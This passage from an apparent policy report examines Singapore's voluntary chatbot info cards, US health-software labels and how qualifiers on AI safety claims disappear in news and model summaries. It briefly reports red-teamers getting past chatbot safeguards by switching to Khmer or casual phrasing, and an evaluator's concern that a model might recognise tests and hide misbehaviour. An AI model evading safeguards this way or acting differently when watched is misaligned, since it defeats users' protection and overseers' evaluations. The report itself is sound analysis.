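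Before a user's first conversation, the deployer should also show a short safety statement and a link to the card. The statement should include a specific caveat from the card; "we take safety seriously" is not enough here either. After that, users should be able to open the card from inside the chatbot, for example through an icon.

Deployers should update the card within a "reasonable time" when a change in the chatbot's abilities or safety meaningfully affects users. IMDA's examples include a different underlying model, much looser or stricter filters, and new features such as web browsing. A minor upgrade or a redesigned screen may not require an update. Deployers should also update the card if many people start using the chatbot for something risky that it was not built for, even if the product has not changed. For example, the card for a homework helper could become misleading if users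 began asking the chatbot about medicines. IMDA also suggests a yearly review, a version number and the date of the last update.

### The sample card for TalkPAL

The guidelines end with a sample card for TalkPAL, an invented general-purpose chatbot that younger people can also use. It helps with tasks such as writing, translation, web search and making images. The card opens with an overview, followed by panels on what TalkPAL does and which uses the deployer prohibits. It then gives an overview of the safety measures, with separate panels on harmful responses, younger users, high-risk queries and healthy usage. The last two panels cover data and feedback.

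IMDA suggests four entries for each type of risk: the harm, the safeguards, how the deployer knows the safeguards work (with any remaining limitations), and what users should do. The table compares the sample and these suggestions with the eight parts of a scoped claim.

| Part | What IMDA shows or suggests | What users may still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The underlying model, the chatbot's version and the date of the last update | Which version the deployer tested |
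| Risk | Panels on four types of harm to users | Which harms the deployer left out |
| Threat actor | No panel or suggested entry | Who might try to get past the safeguards, and how hard |
| Access and deployment surface | Intended and prohibited uses, age limits, and differences between versions of a product | The risks of the same model outside the chatbot |
| Kind of argument | A list of safeguards, which implies a safeguard-based claim | What the model could do if the safeguards failed |
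| Evidence and test conditions | How the deployer knows the safeguards work, in words or numbers | Who ran the tests, for how long and in which languages |
| Residual risk and uncertainty | "Any residual limitations" of the safeguards | How often a safeguard fails |
| Conditions for lapsing | An update after important changes | Which changes would make the current card wrong |

Much of the middle column is optional. A deployer could meet the minimum with four sentences and omit most of it.

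The card has no place for a threat actor because IMDA thinks of users mainly as people whom a chatbot might harm. This makes sense for a consumer label, since parents choosing a homework helper don't need to know whether it could assist a bioterrorist. But some ordinary users also try to get past safeguards. For an age check, a teenager who lies about their age is an attacker, and parents would want to know whether anyone had tested the check against such lies.

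Leaving out the test conditions is a bigger loss. IMDA would accept a description of the testing or "an assurance statement" as evidence, so a deployer could write only that it regularly tests its filters. Teo (2026) gave a good reason to ask for more in the speech that launched the guidelines, *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival*. In January, more than 80 experts from across Asia had tested whether AI applications would leak data. Some teams found that an application refused a harmful request in English but answered it in Khmer, and others got past safeguards with casual local phrasing. The claim "We block harmful requests" could therefore be true only for some languages and phrasings.

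### Who has promised a card

IMDA named six organisations when it launched the guidelines: Google (for its Gemini app), Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines, and Synapxe, which runs technology for Singapore's public health system. News reports differ on what the six promised. Marketing-Interactive reported that they "intend to reference the guidelines" over the next six to 12 months, while Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026) gives the period as 12 months. The Straits Times reported that they "will be rolling out their own versions" of the card within 12 months. This is a much firmer commitment, and an example of how qualifications disappear in news reports.

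The companies' own words support the weaker version. IMDA's *Annex* of statements from five of them contains praise for the guidelines but no promise to publish a card and no date. Teo said that Google would bring together key information about the Gemini app and make it easy to find, but only that Meta would provide clear and accessible information about its AI products.

None of the six appears to have published a card under that name by early December 2026, though the 12 months run until July 2027. Some already give users part of the information. Google has a web page on how the Gemini app works and what its limitations are. DBS tells users of its two chatbots that they are dealing with generative AI and lets them switch to a person, according to Tabla's *AI-Specific Notifications Mandatory for Firms Using Personal Data to Train AI models* (2026). Before the guidelines came out, Singapore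 Airlines told customers in its terms of use that they used its chatbot Kris "at your own risk" and that the airline did not guarantee accurate answers. Such terms protect the airline but don't help passengers work out which answers to check.

The closest thing to a published card is a government notice, SupportGoWhere's undated *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, which describes a chatbot that helps people find public services. It lists what the chatbot can and cannot do, and includes a warning that the chatbot does not assess whether users qualify for a scheme and the instruction "Do not share personal or sensitive information in the chat".

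The notice answers the first of IMDA's four questions well. On the second, it warns that translations may be inaccurate, which is specific enough to act on. On data, it tells users what not to type but not what happens to the text they enter. It links to a contact page for feedback but does not explain how anyone will respond. It gives no test evidence.

IMDA's examples of the chatbots it has in mind include ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika, but none of their makers is among the six early adopters. That leaves out the two companion chatbots among the examples, Character.AI and Replika, which are the products for which IMDA considers emotional harm most important.

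The government has not threatened to make the card compulsory. When a member of parliament asked in September about mandatory disclosures for sensitive uses such as healthcare, MDDI (2026) called the guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and said it would consider how organisations deploy the technology, what harm might arise and how well existing measures work. IMDA hopes the public will hold deployers to what they put on their cards, which would work better for a specific promise than for an assurance statement.

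### A compulsory label for hospital software

IMDA described its guidelines as "amongst the first of its kind in the world", according to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity*. The United States already had a label with legal force, though for a different audience. The Department of Health and Human Services' HTI-1 rule has applied since January 2025 to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health-record software. Such a tool might estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

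Developers of these tools must give the software's users plain-language information on 31 points, which the rule calls source attributes. These include the intended use, the intended patients and users, and uses that the developer cautions against. Developers must also describe the training data, performance measures, and any testing on outside data, including who did it. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals that don't use certified software can lose Medicare payments, so most large vendors need it.

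The American label covers much of what Singapore leaves optional, including test evidence. This is practical because its readers are clinicians and hospital staff, who can use performance figures and may have colleagues to help interpret them. Like Singapore's card, the label has no entry for a threat actor.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, which it called "model card" requirements, to reduce the burden on developers. The proposal was part of a plan to drop or revise more than half of its certification criteria, and the department took comments until 27 February 2026. Without the rule, a large hospital group could still demand the same information in its contracts, but a small clinic would have less bargaining power, much like a consumer who wants to know more about a chatbot.

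### What people understand from labels

There is decent evidence that standard formats help people find information. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) tested website privacy policies on 764 people online. Participants found information faster and more accurately in standardised formats, including a table modelled on a nutrition label, than in ordinary policies. This supports IMDA's plan to put the same four questions on every card, and Teo's complaint that companies scatter the answers across terms of service, privacy notices and other documents.

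A year earlier, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) had published less encouraging results in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, a study of 749 internet users. One format was a "layered" policy, with a summary above the full text. People answered questions faster with it than with an ordinary policy, but less accurately. IMDA recommends layers for its card too. If chatbot users behave the same way, many will miss a limitation that appears only after another click.

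The study also found that better readability scores did not lead to better understanding. IMDA suggests checking cards with the Flesch-Kincaid index, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"We keep you safe" has four one-syllable words and scores about −2 on the Flesch-Kincaid grade scale, below any school grade. "Our filters often miss harmful requests in Khmer" scores about 5. Both are well within IMDA's target of secondary-school level, but the uninformative sentence gets the better score. A deployer therefore has to apply IMDA's rule on substantive disclosures separately.

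*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302. A certification label increased participants' trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy but would do less to settle doubts about how well a system performs.

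Higher trust in a chatbot benefits users only if the chatbot deserves it, though companies might see any increase as a success. A label that made people equally confident in good and bad chatbots would be harmful. Deployers write Singapore's card themselves and nobody checks it before publication, so it is not a certificate. Users may not realize this, particularly when ministers compare the card to a medicine label. Regulators, by contrast, review the evidence for a medicine and its leaflet before approving it for sale.

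### Grades for the strength of evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried something close to the evidence tags that researchers now propose for AI. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not ban a health claim for a dietary supplement because the evidence was inconclusive without first considering whether a disclaimer would keep the claim from misleading people. In 2003 the FDA began ranking health claims from A to D. Level A claims had strong scientific agreement and needed no disclaimer. The required disclaimer for level C described the evidence as "limited and not conclusive", and the one for level D referred to "very limited and preliminary" research.

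Two FDA researchers, Derby and Levy (2005), tested such disclaimers in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims* by showing people product labels with disclaimers in words or with a report-card grade. The words alone did not convey the differences in evidence. The letter grades did better, but people could think a claim with a B had stronger support than the same claim with no grade, even though only the best-supported claims could appear without a disclaimer. In a web survey of 5,642 American adults, Kapsak, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) also found that people had difficulty telling the four levels apart, especially when the label used only words.

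These studies suggest two problems for evidence tags, though they are old and concern health claims on food rather than safety claims about AI. Ordinary readers may not see much difference between labels such as "limited assurance" and "moderate assurance". And if only some companies use tags, a claim with a middling tag could look better or worse than an untagged one, regardless of the evidence behind either. A tag would probably work best if every company had to use it and readers could see the whole scale.

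### Whether a simple label can keep its scope

The best argument for simplicity is that people already make decisions with almost no information. IMDA mentions a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's advice and ended up in hospital. A short warning to check medical advice with a professional might have helped him if he had read it at the right moment, while a system card with a precise account of the model's biological risks would not have.

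The opposing argument is that a simple label can leave out the conditions under which a claim is true. "Suitable for teenagers" could rest on tests in one language with the strictest settings on, and a parent who saw only the label would assume it covered much more. The danger is greatest when a label reassures people, because applying "suitable for teenagers" too broadly may leave a child unprotected, while applying "may make mistakes" too broadly only leads people to check some answers unnecessarily.

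A card therefore needs to state the limits of each reassuring claim beside it, while warnings can stay general. A deployer could write: "We tested our self-harm filter in English and Mandarin. We have not tested it in Malay or Tamil." Most adults could understand this, and a Tamil-speaking parent would learn something important from it. The deployer would have to know which languages it had tested in order to write it.

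## What happens to scoped claims in launch posts and news reports

Few people read system cards or evaluators' reports. Most learn about them from a launch post, a news story or a language model's summary, and a claim can lose some of its stated scope each time it is shortened. The AI examples below are only illustrations, so they can't show how often this happens. Researchers have measured the problem more systematically in health news.

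### METR's estimate in the news

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a useful case because METR heavily qualified its main conclusion and reporters covered it the same day. The conclusion is about the speed of research, not safety, but it is relevant to whether Anthropic had reached a threshold in its safety policy.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the full scope of METR's estimate. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, the models' capabilities were likely improving at about double the earlier rate. It called this highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Brinsa adds that the speed estimate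 was the judgement of most, apparently not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

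Chan and Huamani (2026) covered the assessment for the Associated Press (AP) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They began by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". "Developing its systems" is broader than improving their scores on well-specified tasks, and a reader could take it to mean that Anthropic releases models twice as often. "A year ago" also changes the baseline, because METR's faster period started in October 2025. A literal reader would be comparing November 2026 with November 2025, when the acceleration had already begun.

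Two other outlets shortened the finding in different ways. EconoTimes published *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, described the study in passing as claiming that AI "might be accelerating AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two".

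| METR's qualifier | AP, opening sentence | AP, rest of the story | EconoTimes, headline and subheading | Newsroom America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities on well-specified tasks | Missing | Present | "Benchmark progress" | Missing |
| Compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | "A year ago" | "A year earlier" | Only the start of the faster period | Missing |
| Likely, and around twice | "Around" | "Around" | 1.9 for benchmarks, with "substantial uncertainty" about the broader estimate | "Might be" |
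| Possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Perhaps 80% due to AI | Missing | "Much of the reason" | AI "probably drove much of the gain" | AI gets credit for the whole factor of two |
| Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | Missing | Mentions redactions | Missing | "Heavily redacted" |

The range fared worst, although it may be the most useful qualifier for someone deciding how worried to be. A year at 1.3 times the old rate brings less than 16 months of progress, while a year at 3 times the old rate brings three years of progress.

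Newsroom America's version also overstates what METR attributed to AI. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then have raised the speed from 1.2 to 2 times the old pace, a factor of about 1.7.

The EconoTimes subheading said that METR "cited no decisive evidence" that AI had caused the gain. But Cotra notes that Anthropic had redacted METR's reasons for thinking so. A reader would probably infer that METR had little evidence, when it had evidence it could not publish. The subheading may still be fair, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But like Anthropic's August statement, it could be true and still give the wrong impression.

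### More headlines and two commentators

The summary lines for ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* shortened the AP story further. Both dropped "around" and stated that Anthropic was developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". The wording is identical, so it probably came from the AP.

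Some changes weakened the claim. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) kept "around" and added "reportedly". The headline of *Research group* (2026), in Pennsylvania's Altoona Mirror, reduced the finding to "Anthropic AI development growing", which would be true of almost any AI company in almost any year.

Specialists also dropped qualifiers. Mowshowitz kept METR's baseline and range but left out the limit to well-specified tasks. He also labelled the range a "CI" (confidence interval), which made it look like a statistical result. The range only covered figures that would not surprise METR. METR did report a confidence interval, but it was narrower and applied to the benchmark index.

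Cotra compared the past year with the twelve months before it, whereas METR's baseline covered about nineteen months. In her summary of the findings, she named the benchmark index but did not mention well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, did better in far less space. His first paragraph included the task limit and the tentative 80%, and his second covered the redactions and the spread of estimates. Even with these caveats, he concluded that the central finding was significant.

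The AP story also left out METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion about risk. On the same day, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report and opened the summary by agreeing that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. Chan and Huamani did report METR's criticism that the public report understated the acceleration.

### A reassuring or an alarming summary of the same review

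In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed with the verdict but had major objections to the argument, which made the review easy to summarise misleadingly. Pulseaugur, an AI news aggregator, published a summary by a small Google language model under a title that said METR had found the sabotage risk "low" but urged deeper analysis.

Anthropic's actual rating was "very low" until August, when the company raised it to "low". A reader who saw Pulseaugur's title in the spring and the "low" rating in August would have thought nothing had changed.

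The phrase "METR finds" in the title also makes a review of Anthropic's case look like the result of METR's own investigation. The body of the summary is better because it mentions METR's concerns that the model might recognise tests and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

An alarming headline, such as "Evaluator doubts Anthropic's tests for hidden goals", would also have been accurate. But both this headline and the reassuring one leave out that METR (2026) thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. A fair one-sentence summary would need to say that METR agreed the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but thought some of Anthropic's evidence was weak.

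### From system card to launch post

Companies also shorten their own claims. In the launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". This includes a fair amount of scope for one sentence in a product announcement: two kinds of risk, who gets access, and the argument that safeguards prevent the harm.

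The sentence leaves out who might get past the safeguards, how they were tested and how much risk remains. It also omits Anthropic's judgements that the underlying model was below its thresholds for novel biological weapons and, with less certainty, for automated research. Launch posts are likely to omit this kind of uncertainty because it has nothing to do with why a customer would want the product.

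A rating can mislead even when reporters repeat it exactly. An EconoTimes headline said that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" tier for AI self-improvement. Readers who don't know that "Critical" is a higher tier may think "High" is the top one. The biology results in the system card would be even harder to shorten accurately. If a launch post said only that "experts found the model uncreative at devising threats", readers might assume that the experts had used all their skill to draw out such ideas, when they had prompted the model as a non-specialist might.

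### What research on health news has found

Health researchers have counted how often press releases and news stories go beyond the science. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 resulting news stories, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

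| Exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it when the press release had it | Share of news stories with it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that went beyond the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A claim of cause and effect stronger than the paper's | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

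Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases that universities had approved. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. But the study was observational, so it could not show that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may be independently inclined to exaggerate some research in the same way.

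Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this experimentally in *Claims of causality in health news*. They randomly assigned 312 press releases from nine press offices to four groups. For one group, they suggested changing the headline and main claim to match the strength of the evidence. For another, they suggested adding an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group received both suggestions and a fourth received neither. They then analysed 2,257 news stories.

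The randomised comparison gave only weak results. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had proposed better wording and 52% when they had not. Explicit caveats appeared in 15% and 10% of stories, respectively. The differences were small partly because press offices did not always adopt the suggestions, and some in the comparison groups used cautious wording unprompted.

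The differences were much larger when the researchers compared press releases by their actual wording. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release did, and 32% of the time when it did not. Caveats appeared in 20% of stories when the press release included one, and in almost none when it did not. Unlike the first comparison, this one was not randomised, and press officers who choose careful wording may differ in other ways. The researchers found no sign that cautious wording reduced a press release's coverage.

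Four-fifths of news stories dropped the caveat even in the more favourable comparison. Careful wording in the headline and main claim seems to have survived more often, although the two percentages measure different things. A journalist can cut a separate sentence without changing the rest of the story, but has to rewrite the main claim to remove a qualifier from it.

### How far this applies to AI

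A launch post resembles a university press release. An organisation that wants good coverage writes it to summarise a longer technical document, and reporters with little time may rely on it. AI companies probably have a stronger motive than universities to leave out bad news, since they are selling the product, and a reporter may have only hours to read a system card that runs to hundreds of pages. These are reasons to expect AI companies' wording to influence the news at least as much as universities' wording does.

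But health researchers can usually compare a news story with a published paper, while outsiders could compare news about METR's assessment only with a redacted report. Health news also tends to make a finding sound stronger, whereas a shortened safety claim can err in either direction. It can wrongly reassure people, as "low" might have done for Opus 4.6, or wrongly alarm them. Specialist writers such as Mowshowitz also read system cards closely and quote them at length, which happens to few university press releases.

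No one appears to have repeated the health studies with AI safety claims. A researcher could do so with fairly little effort by checking whether a random sample of news stories include each part of the scoped claims in the original system cards.

### Summaries by language models

More people now get their news from language models, which can also drop the limits on a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and checked whether each drew a broader conclusion than the original. Turning "the treatment worked in these patients" into "the treatment works" would count, as would turning a finding into a recommendation.

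Most of the models overgeneralised in their summaries even when the researchers asked for accuracy, and asking for it seemed to make the problem worse. Some models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the exact rates are out of date. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that later models have fixed the problem. The texts they tested were scientific and mostly medical. Safety claims may lose their scope more easily, because a phrase such as "for people without training in biology" is easy to mistake for background detail.

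*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45% of about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded the answers, and the most common problems were with sourcing. The study did not measure lost qualifications specifically, so it is better evidence that people should treat such answers carefully than that assistants leave out scope.

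### Putting the scope in the headline sentence

The health trial suggests putting the most important limit inside the main claim, where it is harder to cut. This need not take more space: the EconoTimes headline has ten words, three fewer than the AP's, and gives the measure, the size of the change and the date it began. "Benchmark" comes directly before "progress", so an editor who trims the end of the sentence will not lose it.

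METR could have offered reporters a sentence such as "Anthropic's benchmark progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly thanks to AI", and added in a second sentence that the true factor might be nearer 1.3 or 3 and that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. A news report that quoted only the first sentence would omit the range, but it would still show that the claim was about benchmarks and that the cause was uncertain.

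A headline doesn't have room for all eight parts of a scoped claim, so the writer has to decide which omission would mislead people most. For the invented Model X, the company could replace "Model X is safe to release" with "Model X's filters held up against twelve hired testers for 40 hours each". Readers would learn that the argument depends on filters and that the test was small, but the headline would leave out the one-in-five success rate that the test could not rule out, which might matter more. A company may also not want to draw attention to how few testers it used.

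Another option is to publish a two- or three-sentence summary for quotation that states the claim, its main limit and the remaining uncertainty. This would help reporters on a deadline and give language models something accurate to copy. But reporters may not use it. METR opened its review of the August report with one sentence covering both of its main verdicts, and the AP quoted a different passage.

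A quotable summary could also spread a company's favourable wording more easily, as exaggerated press releases did in the study by Sumner and colleagues. An outside reviewer who had seen the full evidence could approve the summary or write a competing one. If the company controls redactions, as Anthropic did in November, the reviewer should at least be free to state how confident the public can be without seeing the redacted evidence.

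Peters and Chin-Yee recommend instructing models that write summaries to report findings in the past tense and attribute them to the study. "METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving" is harder to mistake for a general law than "AI is doubling the speed of AI research". They also suggest testing models for overgeneralisation before relying on their summaries. Developers could add safety claims to these tests and check whether the summaries still include the attacker, the version and the safeguards.

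Some claims will remain hard to retell because the measure is complicated. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review thought that people often misread METR's earlier chart of AI progress for this reason. The chart showed how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person, which readers can easily confuse with how long the model can work. To avoid such mistakes, an evaluator could show the headline sentence to a few people outside the field before publishing it and ask what they think it means.
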